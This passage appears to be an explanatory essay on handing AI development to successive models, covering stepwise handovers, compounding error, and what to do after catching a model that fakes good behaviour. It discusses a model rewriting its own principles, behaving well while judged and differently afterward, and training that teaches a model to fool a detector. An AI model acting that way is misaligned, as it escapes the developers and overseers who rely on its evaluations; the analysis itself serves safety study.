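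Many people would welcome the edit about the company, but it changes whose interests come first, and the model made that change itself. Pu and colleagues hold that revisions to the rules for a system's behaviour need somebody's authorisation as well as a test of their effects. If a model may rewrite its principles whenever it thinks the result is good, each later edit needs approval only from a model that earlier edits have already changed.

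### Handing over in small steps

Developers already rely on current models to build the next ones. *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026) reports Anthropic's figure from May that its model Claude had written 80% of the code the company merged into its software. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, estimated in a report for Anthropic that the company's benchmark scores had improved as much in one year as they previously would have in two. With substantial uncertainty, it attributed 80% of the acceleration to AI help with writing code. Anthropic removed from the published report what METR considered its most useful evidence, so outsiders can't check the estimate.

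One proposal for keeping this process safe is to hand over in small steps. Suppose developers train an AI that works like a careful human researcher with three months to spend on a problem, and check it as thoroughly as they can. Several copies of it then help build and check an AI that does six months' worth of work, which does the same for one that does a year's worth. Twelve doublings lead from three months to 1,024 years. Each successor's work is only slightly harder than its predecessor's, so there is no obvious reason for good behavior to change abruptly from one step to the next.

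Supporters of having each AI model build and judge its successor accept that a model could behave well while its predecessor is judging it and plan to act differently once it is building the next one. They think people's main job is to detect or prevent this in the early models. After that, each generation would have both the motive and the ability to watch for it in the next. In their view, the people who start the process could never control the last AI in the line, but they would have grounds to trust it.

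Critics doubt nearly every part of this. Ten researchers working for three months can't always replace one working for thirty, because some problems need a long chain of thought in which each step depends on the one before. Models that are safe individually may not be safe as a group. Developers can train a model on tasks with checkable answers, but good performance on those tasks may not carry over to judging whether a successor is safe, which has no checkable answer.

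Errors can also accumulate across steps. If each of the twelve handovers has an independent 99% chance of preserving the goal, the whole line has about an 89% chance. To break even by the calculation for the two registers, each step would have to succeed about 99.84% of the time. Supporters reply that errors need not add up if each generation checks for them, perhaps by building several different successors that can notice one another's faults. This is a fair reply for random errors, but it is weaker if the successors all come from the same starting model, because they may then share the fault.

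The sharpest disagreement is about what to do after catching a model that fakes good behaviour. Developers can train it until the detector finds nothing, but that may only teach it to fool the detector. Supporters of this training suggest keeping a second detector out of it and using that one to check whether the fault is gone. This helps the first time, but a pass becomes weaker evidence each time developers go back and try again. If they try 100 training methods that all fail to remove the fault, and the second detector misses it 5% of the time, about five of the methods will appear to have worked.

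If a new model is much stronger than the last, its developer could also wait, perhaps for 60 to 90 days, and test it before letting it help build the next one.

The timing makes sense given the experiments on subliminal learning. Once a model has written training data for its successor, developers may be unable to filter out its influence, so finding a fault is most useful before the model writes any. But if each of the twelve doublings produced a model strong enough to trigger the delay, the waiting alone would take two to three years. And 90 days of tests would still be little help in detecting a model that behaves differently in work lasting longer than that.
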